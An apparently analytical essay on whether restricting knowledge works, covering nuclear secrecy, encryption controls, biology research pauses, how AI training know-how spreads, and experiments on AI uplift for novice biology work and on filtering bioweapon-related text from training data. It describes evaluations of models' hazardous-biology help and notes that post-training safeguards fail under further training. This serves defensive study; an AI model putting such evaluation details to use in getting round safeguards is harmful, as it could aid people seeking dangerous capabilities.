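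The Soviet Union therefore knew how to build a working bomb by about the time the Americans dropped theirs, but needed four more years to test one. In August 1945 it didn't know where its uranium would come from. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had tried to buy up the world's supply, and in December he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which they estimated saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, about half of them looking for or mining uranium. Problems at the plants also caused delays. The first plutonium production reactor had to close for a year, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

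American officials overrated these controls. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), by July 1948 the agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and it repeated this forecast five days before the first Soviet test. Its analysts believed that a lack of rich ore and Western limits on equipment exports would slow the programme. But Soviet engineers made do with ore that was often only 1–2% uranium, whereas the Americans had ore of 50% or more.

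The CIA also had good evidence that its forecast was wrong. A source at an East German chemical plant reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3–5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was producing uranium metal, and the shipments implied output of up to 60 tons of metal a month. Large physical programmes do leave traces like this, but the analysts dismissed the report because the implied output exceeded what they thought the Soviet Union could mine.

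After Hiroshima, the US government could no longer hide the most useful fact about the bomb, which was that it worked. It also deliberately released a good deal of information. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official history published in August 1945, disclosed that the Columbia group had been working on a mixture of graphite and uranium by June 1940. In 1946 the army wanted to release more wartime research where this was safe (APS News, 2024).

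### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly after 1949

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of "restricted data", which was secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. Britain lost access, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. In January 1947 it decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Like the Soviet Union, Britain started with much of the necessary knowledge but still spent years building reactors and plants.

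Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and there is no well-publicised report of a terrorist group having one. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this. But governments also guarded fissile material, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, international inspectors track it in states that have promised not to build weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one, or relied on an ally that had one.

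These causes operated together, so secrecy's contribution can't be measured precisely. Fissile material seems to have been the larger obstacle, because the Soviet and British programmes both took years after the main secrets were known. A small group would find the material even harder to obtain, since it could hardly build a reactor in secret.

Secrets about producing fissile material may be worth more than secrets about designing bombs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably knowledge of how to make advanced chips rather than how to train a model.

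### Encryption: control without a scarce material

From 1954 the American government controlled encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. Until the 1970s two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). In their scheme each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key that decrypts it.

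In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, a practical method of this kind. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to a published power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by another published number, n. The recipient can reverse this because he knows the two prime numbers whose product is n. Nobody has found a fast way for an ordinary computer to work out those primes when n is large enough.

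Export controls were a poor barrier to the spread of public-key cryptography. Anyone abroad could read the journals, and a programmer could implement the method in a few lines of code that ran on ordinary computers. Secrecy also failed to prevent rediscovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found essentially the same methods by the mid-1970s, but their work stayed classified until 1997, when the open versions were already in use worldwide.

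In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. US export controls treated a printed book more leniently than the same code on a disk, which made them look absurd and easy to evade.

The Clinton administration then tried to control hardware. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was designed to encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting the police decode them with a court order. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and the government abandoned it in 1996. The chip could have worked as a control only if people had needed it to encrypt their messages, but they already had software that did this without a back door.

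In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 it lifted most limits on exporting retail and open-source encryption. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales. A doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, had also won a court ruling that code could count as protected speech.

However, the controls did slow the spread of products. American companies often exported versions with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values, so a well-equipped attacker in the 1990s could try them all. For years many ordinary users abroad had weak encryption in their American software, even though any specialist could read how to make it stronger. This might have helped American intelligence, but it did little to stop a foreign government or a careful criminal, who could use other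 encryption.

### Biology: pauses, papers and a secret programme

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that new bacteria might cause disease. The pause limited experiments but did not require scientists to hide results. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The pause seems to have held reasonably well. It was short, few laboratories could do the work, and biologists knew they would probably be allowed to resume.

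Scientists found it much harder to withhold results that already existed. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In December an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. But public health laboratories wanted those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and officials had no workable way to share the details only with people who had a legitimate need for them. In March 2012 the board supported publication after seeing revised manuscripts, although it split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

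The board's request therefore delayed publication of the details by about six months. In January 2012 the researchers began their own pause on such experiments, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some research of this kind. A funding pause can last longer than a secret because it doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who already know the results, but it doesn't bind laboratories with private or foreign funding.

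A ban on research may achieve little if nobody can check compliance, as the Soviet Union showed. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme for about two decades. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. The treaty had no inspections, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992. Inspectors might have struggled even with a right of access, because fermenters and virus laboratories have many innocent uses, which makes weapons work there easier to disguise than uranium enrichment.

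### Four conditions for successful restriction

These cases suggest that restricting knowledge works best when the knowledge is hard to rediscover, censors can identify it, few people hold it, and using it requires a scarce physical input. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the history above.

| Case | Hard to rediscover? | Easy to identify? | Few holders? | Scarce input? | What happened |
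|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission neutrons, 1939 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published within weeks |
| American bomb research, 1940–45 | Partly | Mostly | At first | Yes | Journals kept silent, but spies got the design |
| Public-key encryption, 1976–2000 | No | Yes | No | No | Ideas spread freely, strong products more slowly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Pause held for months |
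| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Partly | Yes | At first | Partly | Published in full after about six months |

The 1939 attempt met three of the four conditions but failed because one laboratory didn't want to take part. Success also depends on laboratories' willingness, and by the summer of 1940 the war had made them willing to cooperate.

There are almost as many conditions as cases, so nobody can tell from the table which condition mattered most. The conditions were also derived from these cases, so using the cases to test them would be circular. These episodes are famous partly because they ended dramatically. If a government has quietly suppressed an idea that nobody rediscovered, historians may not know about it. The same bias hides research that people abandoned for fear of breaking a rule. The standard account of a well-known case can also be wrong. The graphite story, for example, owed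 a good deal to Heisenberg, who blamed Bothe after the war.

### How well algorithmic know-how fits

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Sastry and colleagues are much more doubtful that governments can keep algorithms from spreading. Nuclear history partly supports both positions.

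Nuclear science was not especially hard to rediscover. In 1939, physicists in New York and Paris detected fission neutrons within weeks of each other. Soviet physicists estimated the size of a bomb without seeing the British calculation, but Soviet scientists were stuck on questions that they could answer only with plutonium. Some AI know-how is similarly hard to gain without the hardware. For example, engineers learn how to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips largely by doing it. Methods that a student can test on a few chips are more like the neutron measurements, and Barnett's analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that they make up a large share of AI research. Chip controls could make the know-how that requires more chips harder to rediscover.

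Censors would have more trouble identifying dangerous AI research than dangerous nuclear research. An expert can recognise a critical mass or a bomb design, although even the Berkeley physicists missed the significance of what they had found. The transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, which a censor looking for weapons would have had no reason to stop. An agency could instead restrict any method that saves a lot of compute, but that would include much of ordinary machine learning.

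In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal editor, John Tate. AI researchers can post papers online without asking an editor, and they often take what they know with them when they change companies. Unpublished knowledge inside a few leading AI companies is more like the nuclear case. Another similarity is that, as Barnett points out, fairly few people can advance the frontier. But Breit's colleagues shared an enemy and had no products to sell, whereas AI companies compete with each other, as do their governments.

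The best argument for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that training a frontier model also requires a scarce physical input. But physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Uranium remained an obstacle for the Soviet Union even after Fuchs gave away the design, but a leaked training method that is more efficient reduces the number of chips the recipient needs. Governments that want to restrict algorithmic know-how would therefore do better to start while chips are still a serious obstacle than to wait until chip controls have failed.

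## Research records: how AI know-how is made and how fast it spreads

How much limits on chips or publication would slow AI research depends on what researchers need to make discoveries and how soon others can copy them. Published papers and model release dates provide a fair amount of evidence on both.

### What 36 innovations cost

Papers on new training methods often describe their experiments in enough detail for a reader to work out how much computation they took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pre-training innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train every model in the experiments, and recorded the speed of the chips where he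 could find it.

Nine of the 36 needed negligible computation. Most of the nine are better ways to spread a calculation over many chips. These methods don't change the result mathematically, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, although they may need a lot of chips for a short time. For example, Microsoft's ZeRO, which divides a model's memory between chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s but hardly any FLOP.

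The experiments behind the other innovations used very different amounts of compute. The last column of this table gives the time eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need to repeat them, if the models fitted in their memory.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run part of the transformer) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
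| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when a model runs) | 2023 | 2 × 10^21 | 1 week |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to divide compute between model size and data) | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words ahead) | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | 4 years |

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would limiting them to hardware as fast as eight H100s. Proposed caps are far looser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and no innovation on the list took that much, even counting all of a paper's experiments. Barnett also doubts that American chip controls slow algorithmic research in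 rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for it.

But the figure of one half is an average over about a decade. Going by the dates in Barnett's list, the GPT-2 cap would have ruled out about a quarter of the innovations from before 2023 and all eight from 2024. The list probably exaggerates the change, since developers tend to cite their own work, and seven of those eight came from Meta and DeepSeek, which had enough chips for big experiments. The estimate for the hardware cap is also shaky, because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 innovations, and 12 of the 13 without them used more computation than GPT-2.

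The computation used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding nine innovations that needed almost none. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, because the computation a dollar buys grew much more slowly. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research, but it would be 10 to 100 times below the computation developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

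However, the rise in compute use doesn't prove that researchers need more of it. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. On the other hand, the papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up in larger models, and this work can take a lot of compute. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computation for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including trial and error.

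The biggest omission from Barnett's list is unpublished work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret and run some of the largest experiments, so their unpublished innovations may well have taken more compute than those on the list. If so, a compute cap would have ruled out more than half of all innovations, but nobody outside these companies can check.

### Whether small experiments find what works at scale

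Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. They think compute limits would also slow discovery. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look mediocre in a small test, and researchers may drop it. Some methods might even improve large models but make small ones worse.

Barnett's figures can be used to test this idea on the two innovations that matter most in Gundlach and colleagues' account, the transformer and the Chinchilla result. The transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at the scale of 2017 it already needed about 77 times less compute than the older LSTM design. A GPT-2 cap would therefore not have hidden it. The Chinchilla result corrected an earlier OpenAI rule for dividing compute between model size and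 data, which was wrong partly because OpenAI had experimented on models that were too small. The correction took 10^23 FLOP, so the same cap would have ruled it out.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction cut it by another factor of 3.7. Small experiments led researchers to the mistake that Chinchilla corrected, but also to the transformer, which saved far more compute. Two cases are too few to establish a rule.

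Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make the same distinction between the scale at which researchers first find a method and the scale at which it helps. They tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. Methods that should help at any scale, such as a better way to encode word order, together cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Methods that should help mainly at large scale made the smaller model worse and made little net difference to the larger one. These results fit the theory, but the experiments didn't reach the scale at which those methods are supposed to help.

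Researchers also disagree about how much compute is saved by the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving as a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies. One found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. In both, the saving keeps growing with compute.

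Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that a cap on training runs would reduce governments' need to restrict research. It adds that if governments let training runs grow, restricting research will work less well than people expect, because better methods become easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, for example, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold. Both conclusions rest mostly on evidence from pre-training. Forethought suspects that the methods behind recent reasoning models also depend on scale, but it found no conclusive evidence.

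One argument for secrecy is that a discovery may take a lot of compute to make but almost none to pass on. The Chinchilla result can be stated in one sentence (model size and data should grow in equal proportion), and Rethink Priorities estimates that it cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds. If the developers with the most chips kept such results to themselves, competitors without those chips probably couldn't find them on their own.

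### How long copying takes

Developers can take up published methods within months. Researchers at Meta published multi-token prediction in April 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, released that December, used a version of it. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside the company, and seven of those were wholly or partly American. DeepSeek took longer to adopt some of the others. Microsoft had published a method for training with less precise numbers 14 months before V3's release. DeepSeek's engineers got these methods to work at some unknown time before the release, so the true lags are shorter.

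Copying a whole model is much harder. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained a better model, Gopher, seven months later. But it took 23 months for anyone trying to replicate GPT-3 to succeed and publish the result, which Meta did in May 2022 with OPT-175B. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had also tried but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

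The main obstacle was compute, followed by engineers who knew how to train models of that size. Data and algorithmic ideas were minor obstacles, mostly because the ideas were public. Compute and know-how can partly replace each other. According to Rethink Priorities, a developer with about $10 million for compute needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. With $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have done it. These are one researcher's estimates with wide margins, but they suggest that keeping engineering know-how secret would make outsiders pay several times more for the same model. That would stop some groups but have little effect on a large company or a state.

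DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they hadn't realised how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably they improved with scale. Rethink Priorities guesses that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover this (90% interval 1 to 18 months). Publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the strongest accelerating factor in the case studies. A company that wants to keep such knowledge from its competitors would therefore have to hide its product as well as its papers.

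Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a more recent case. OpenAI showed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly to o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and published its weights and a paper on the method. The central idea was to reward a model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing time. By the end of February, Google, Anthropic and xAI had released reasoning models too.

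The unpublished o1 method took about four months to match, and the published GPT-3 method took almost two years. Secrecy didn't speed up copying; GPT-3 was expensive to train for its time, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a strong model it already had. DeepSeek had also probably started work on the idea before it saw o1, and OpenAI later accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Still, the comparison suggests that the cost of the work and the experience of the staff affect the speed of copying more than publication does.

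All these lags are counted from a public announcement. If a company uses a method privately for a year before announcing it, its lead is a year longer than the lag shown here.

### How know-how leaves a company

AI know-how also spreads by routes other than papers. Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models and software for training on many chips each make the next large model easier to build. None of these provides a finished system, so a rule that covers only weights and papers would miss much of what spreads. People also learn by studying released models, and developers can train on those models' outputs.

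Employees take a lot of know-how with them when they change jobs. The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021 included several co-authors of the GPT-3 paper, who already knew how OpenAI had trained the model. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies can still sue over files and other trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material before a planned move to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing.

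The best-known criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the systems that connect them while working with Chinese technology companies. He began copying in 2022, prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The conviction may deter others, but it came too late to protect these secrets.

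Such cases can't show how much know-how spreads through theft, because thieves who are never caught don't appear in court records. Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its study because they did not seem to have mattered for models like GPT-3. That was reasonable when companies published most of their methods, but thieves have more to gain as companies withhold more.

### What companies already withhold

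AI companies have become more secretive without any law requiring it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, according to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. That same year, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computation. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI had earlier held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind had held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models.

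DeepMind went further in 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company now vets papers more strictly. The rules include a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. The restrictions could affect the whole field, since DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to the news site Sifted.

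DeepMind's reported motive was mostly commercial. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work that made Google's own models look weak or described weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither kind of paper would help anyone train a dangerous model, and a paper about weaknesses might help people use one safely. If a government left secrecy to companies, they would keep too little secret where publishing attracts customers or staff, and too much where a result is embarrassing.

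A six-month embargo gives insiders a moderate lead. If outsiders who are a year behind need g times as much compute as insiders, those who are six months behind need √g times as much, which is 1.7 times if g is 3 and almost eight times if g is 60. These figures assume that the embargo covers all new methods and that nobody leaks or rediscovers them. Rethink Priorities guessed that rediscovery would have taken about six months for GPT-3, so a longer embargo might add little.

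Voluntary norms are meant to keep self-interest out of decisions about when to publish risky research. Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies set up boards that include members of their safety and security teams to review risky papers before publication. Researchers would store date-stamped copies of unpublished findings in private archives so that they could later prove who was first. Breit's committee offered physicists a similar arrangement in 1940. Partnership on AI suggests ways to delay publication, such as publishing on a date announced in advance or waiting until another group is close to the same result.

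These norms are weakest when only some developers follow them. Partnership on AI gives the example of an organisation that delays a release to work on safeguards, while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any. Conferences can also discourage caution by rejecting papers whose authors won't share their data. Young researchers may prefer an employer that lets them publish everything, which gives even a cautious company a reason to be lenient.

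### Whether secrecy has opened a gap

If secret methods gave a company a big advantage, its models should perform better than others trained with the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, progress shared by the whole field and the identity of the developer. They attributed the rest to the individual model.

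Some developers use compute more efficiently than others. Microsoft's models needed about 60 times less compute than those of small developers to reach the same score, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times less. But at the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2, the best at the start, and OpenAI's own methods contributed little to the higher score. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate because OpenAI hasn't published one, but Mertens and colleagues found the same general pattern when they left out such estimates.

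The ranking of developers doesn't fit well with the idea that secrecy produced these advantages. Microsoft and Nvidia ranked highest, and both have released the weights of small, efficient models. Nvidia's Minitron, for instance, was cut down and distilled from a larger model, whose training compute isn't counted in Minitron's total. Converting the published coefficients for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way gives advantages of roughly tenfold and ninefold over small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that neither can be reliably distinguished from no advantage. A "secret sauce" in this sense can also be good data, skilled engineers or training aimed at the test.

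Even within one company, know-how doesn't transfer reliably from one model to the next. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and release date. A competitor who obtained a company's recipe might therefore get disappointing results.

Nobody has yet shown that the recent turn to secrecy widened the gap between AI developers. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to track changes over time, so they assume that each developer's advantage stays constant. Their data also stop just before the report about DeepMind's embargo, and they exclude reasoning models, where secret methods might matter more. But they find that for small, efficient models, proprietary methods contributed about as much as shared progress. This suggests secrecy could slow the spread of such models to people with little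 compute, even if it does little for a company's position at the frontier.

If a company discovers a method and keeps it secret, its models should score higher on benchmarks for the compute they use. Outsiders can therefore use benchmark records to estimate roughly how much, at most, secret methods have improved released models. They can't do this for models that companies use only internally, because they see neither the papers nor the scores.

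## Experiments on withholding hazardous knowledge from people and models

Publication records show how fast AI know-how spread, but not what effect withholding it would have had. Controlled experiments can measure that effect by comparing people or models that have particular knowledge with similar ones that don't. Researchers have mostly run these experiments on hazardous biology, because they worry that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

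### What to compare a model with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step framework. First, an analyst specifies who might misuse a model and how. Second, the analyst describes the risk that already exists without open-weight models, and third, the existing defences against it. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to this risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

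Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, open-weight models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Both judgements date from early 2024, and the second is probably out of date. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

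Experiments on hazardous biological knowledge measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the best other sources they have. The natural comparison is the open internet, since an amateur without a model would use it. Uplift can be large even if every fact is public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

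According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations don't systematically measure models against existing tools. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a small trial that compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. Novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection describes it as not statistically significant.

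A regulator who compares each model only with the previous one can miss how small increases accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raised an amateur's chance of success by 10%, together they would raise it 2.6-fold, yet the regulator might approve every one.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

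The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had a well-stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

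People with models did better on other measures. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of people without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the results as a whole are more consistent with a modest benefit than with no benefit.

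A common explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by watching and practising rather than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But growing cells, which the researchers expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, was easier than they had thought. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, complains in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* of answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, later analysed the participants' chats and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

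This affects how long the result will hold, because newer models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can make up for a person's lack of manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, although Reflection says it has begun some early ones.

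### Novices at a computer, and experts

Models help novices much more with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, so it slightly exaggerates the gain in accuracy. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and expert virologists 22.2%. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

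These results don't contradict the laboratory trial, because a mistake on a test affects only one question but a mistake in a laboratory, such as using the wrong material, can ruin weeks of work.

In one of the tests, novices with models did no better than those without, scoring 53% against 58%. The researchers had given all participants the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, which would mean that a model helps mainly by replacing a source its user can't find. The result is only weak evidence for this, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

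Experts may benefit differently, since they can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials with experts. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild benefit that wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic found no significant benefit for 30 experts who used Claude 3. Both models are now several generations old.

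*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts could be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to apply new knowledge but not discover it. Regulators would probably learn more from a laboratory trial with trained biologists who have never worked on viruses than from another trial with novices.

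### What the laboratory trial implies for restrictions

Hong and colleagues compared access to the internet alone with access to the internet plus AI, so their result estimates how much a model restriction could achieve against novices if it worked perfectly. With the models of mid-2025, it would probably achieve little.

The trial can't show whether information restrictions would work, because both groups had the same public information. To test that, researchers would need a third group without online access to the relevant papers and protocols. The chatbot added little to the hazardous information already available, but that doesn't show the information is harmless.

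The trial does show that public information isn't enough for most novices. Of the 76 people in the internet group, 71 failed despite having a ready laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. An information restriction could only stop the few who would otherwise succeed, but stopping them matters most when one success could be a catastrophe.

Small average effects can matter for the same reason. Suppose that 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone, as in the trial. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that AI multiplies success on these tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. With AI, 87 of the 1,000 would succeed, with an interval from 46 to 155. Far fewer would succeed at making a weapon, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps separately. But a "null" result can be compatible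 with an increase that would worry a government.

### Removing hazardous text from training data

Developers can withhold knowledge from a model as well as from people. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on the full text collection and others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

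The researchers compiled a list of suspicious terms from papers on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. For a looser filter, they used a small AI classifier in the final stage to put harmless documents back. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

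O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but not itself dangerous. The full test is a poor measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. On a harder version, which hid the alternative answers from the models, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no clear loss in tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading. However, a filter that removes one document in twelve could have side effects that standard tests miss.

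The filtering also held up better than other safeguards. The models still lacked most of the knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training usually fail after less than a tenth as much further training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they think good data may be harder to get than computing power. The data and questions for WMDP cost more than $200,000.

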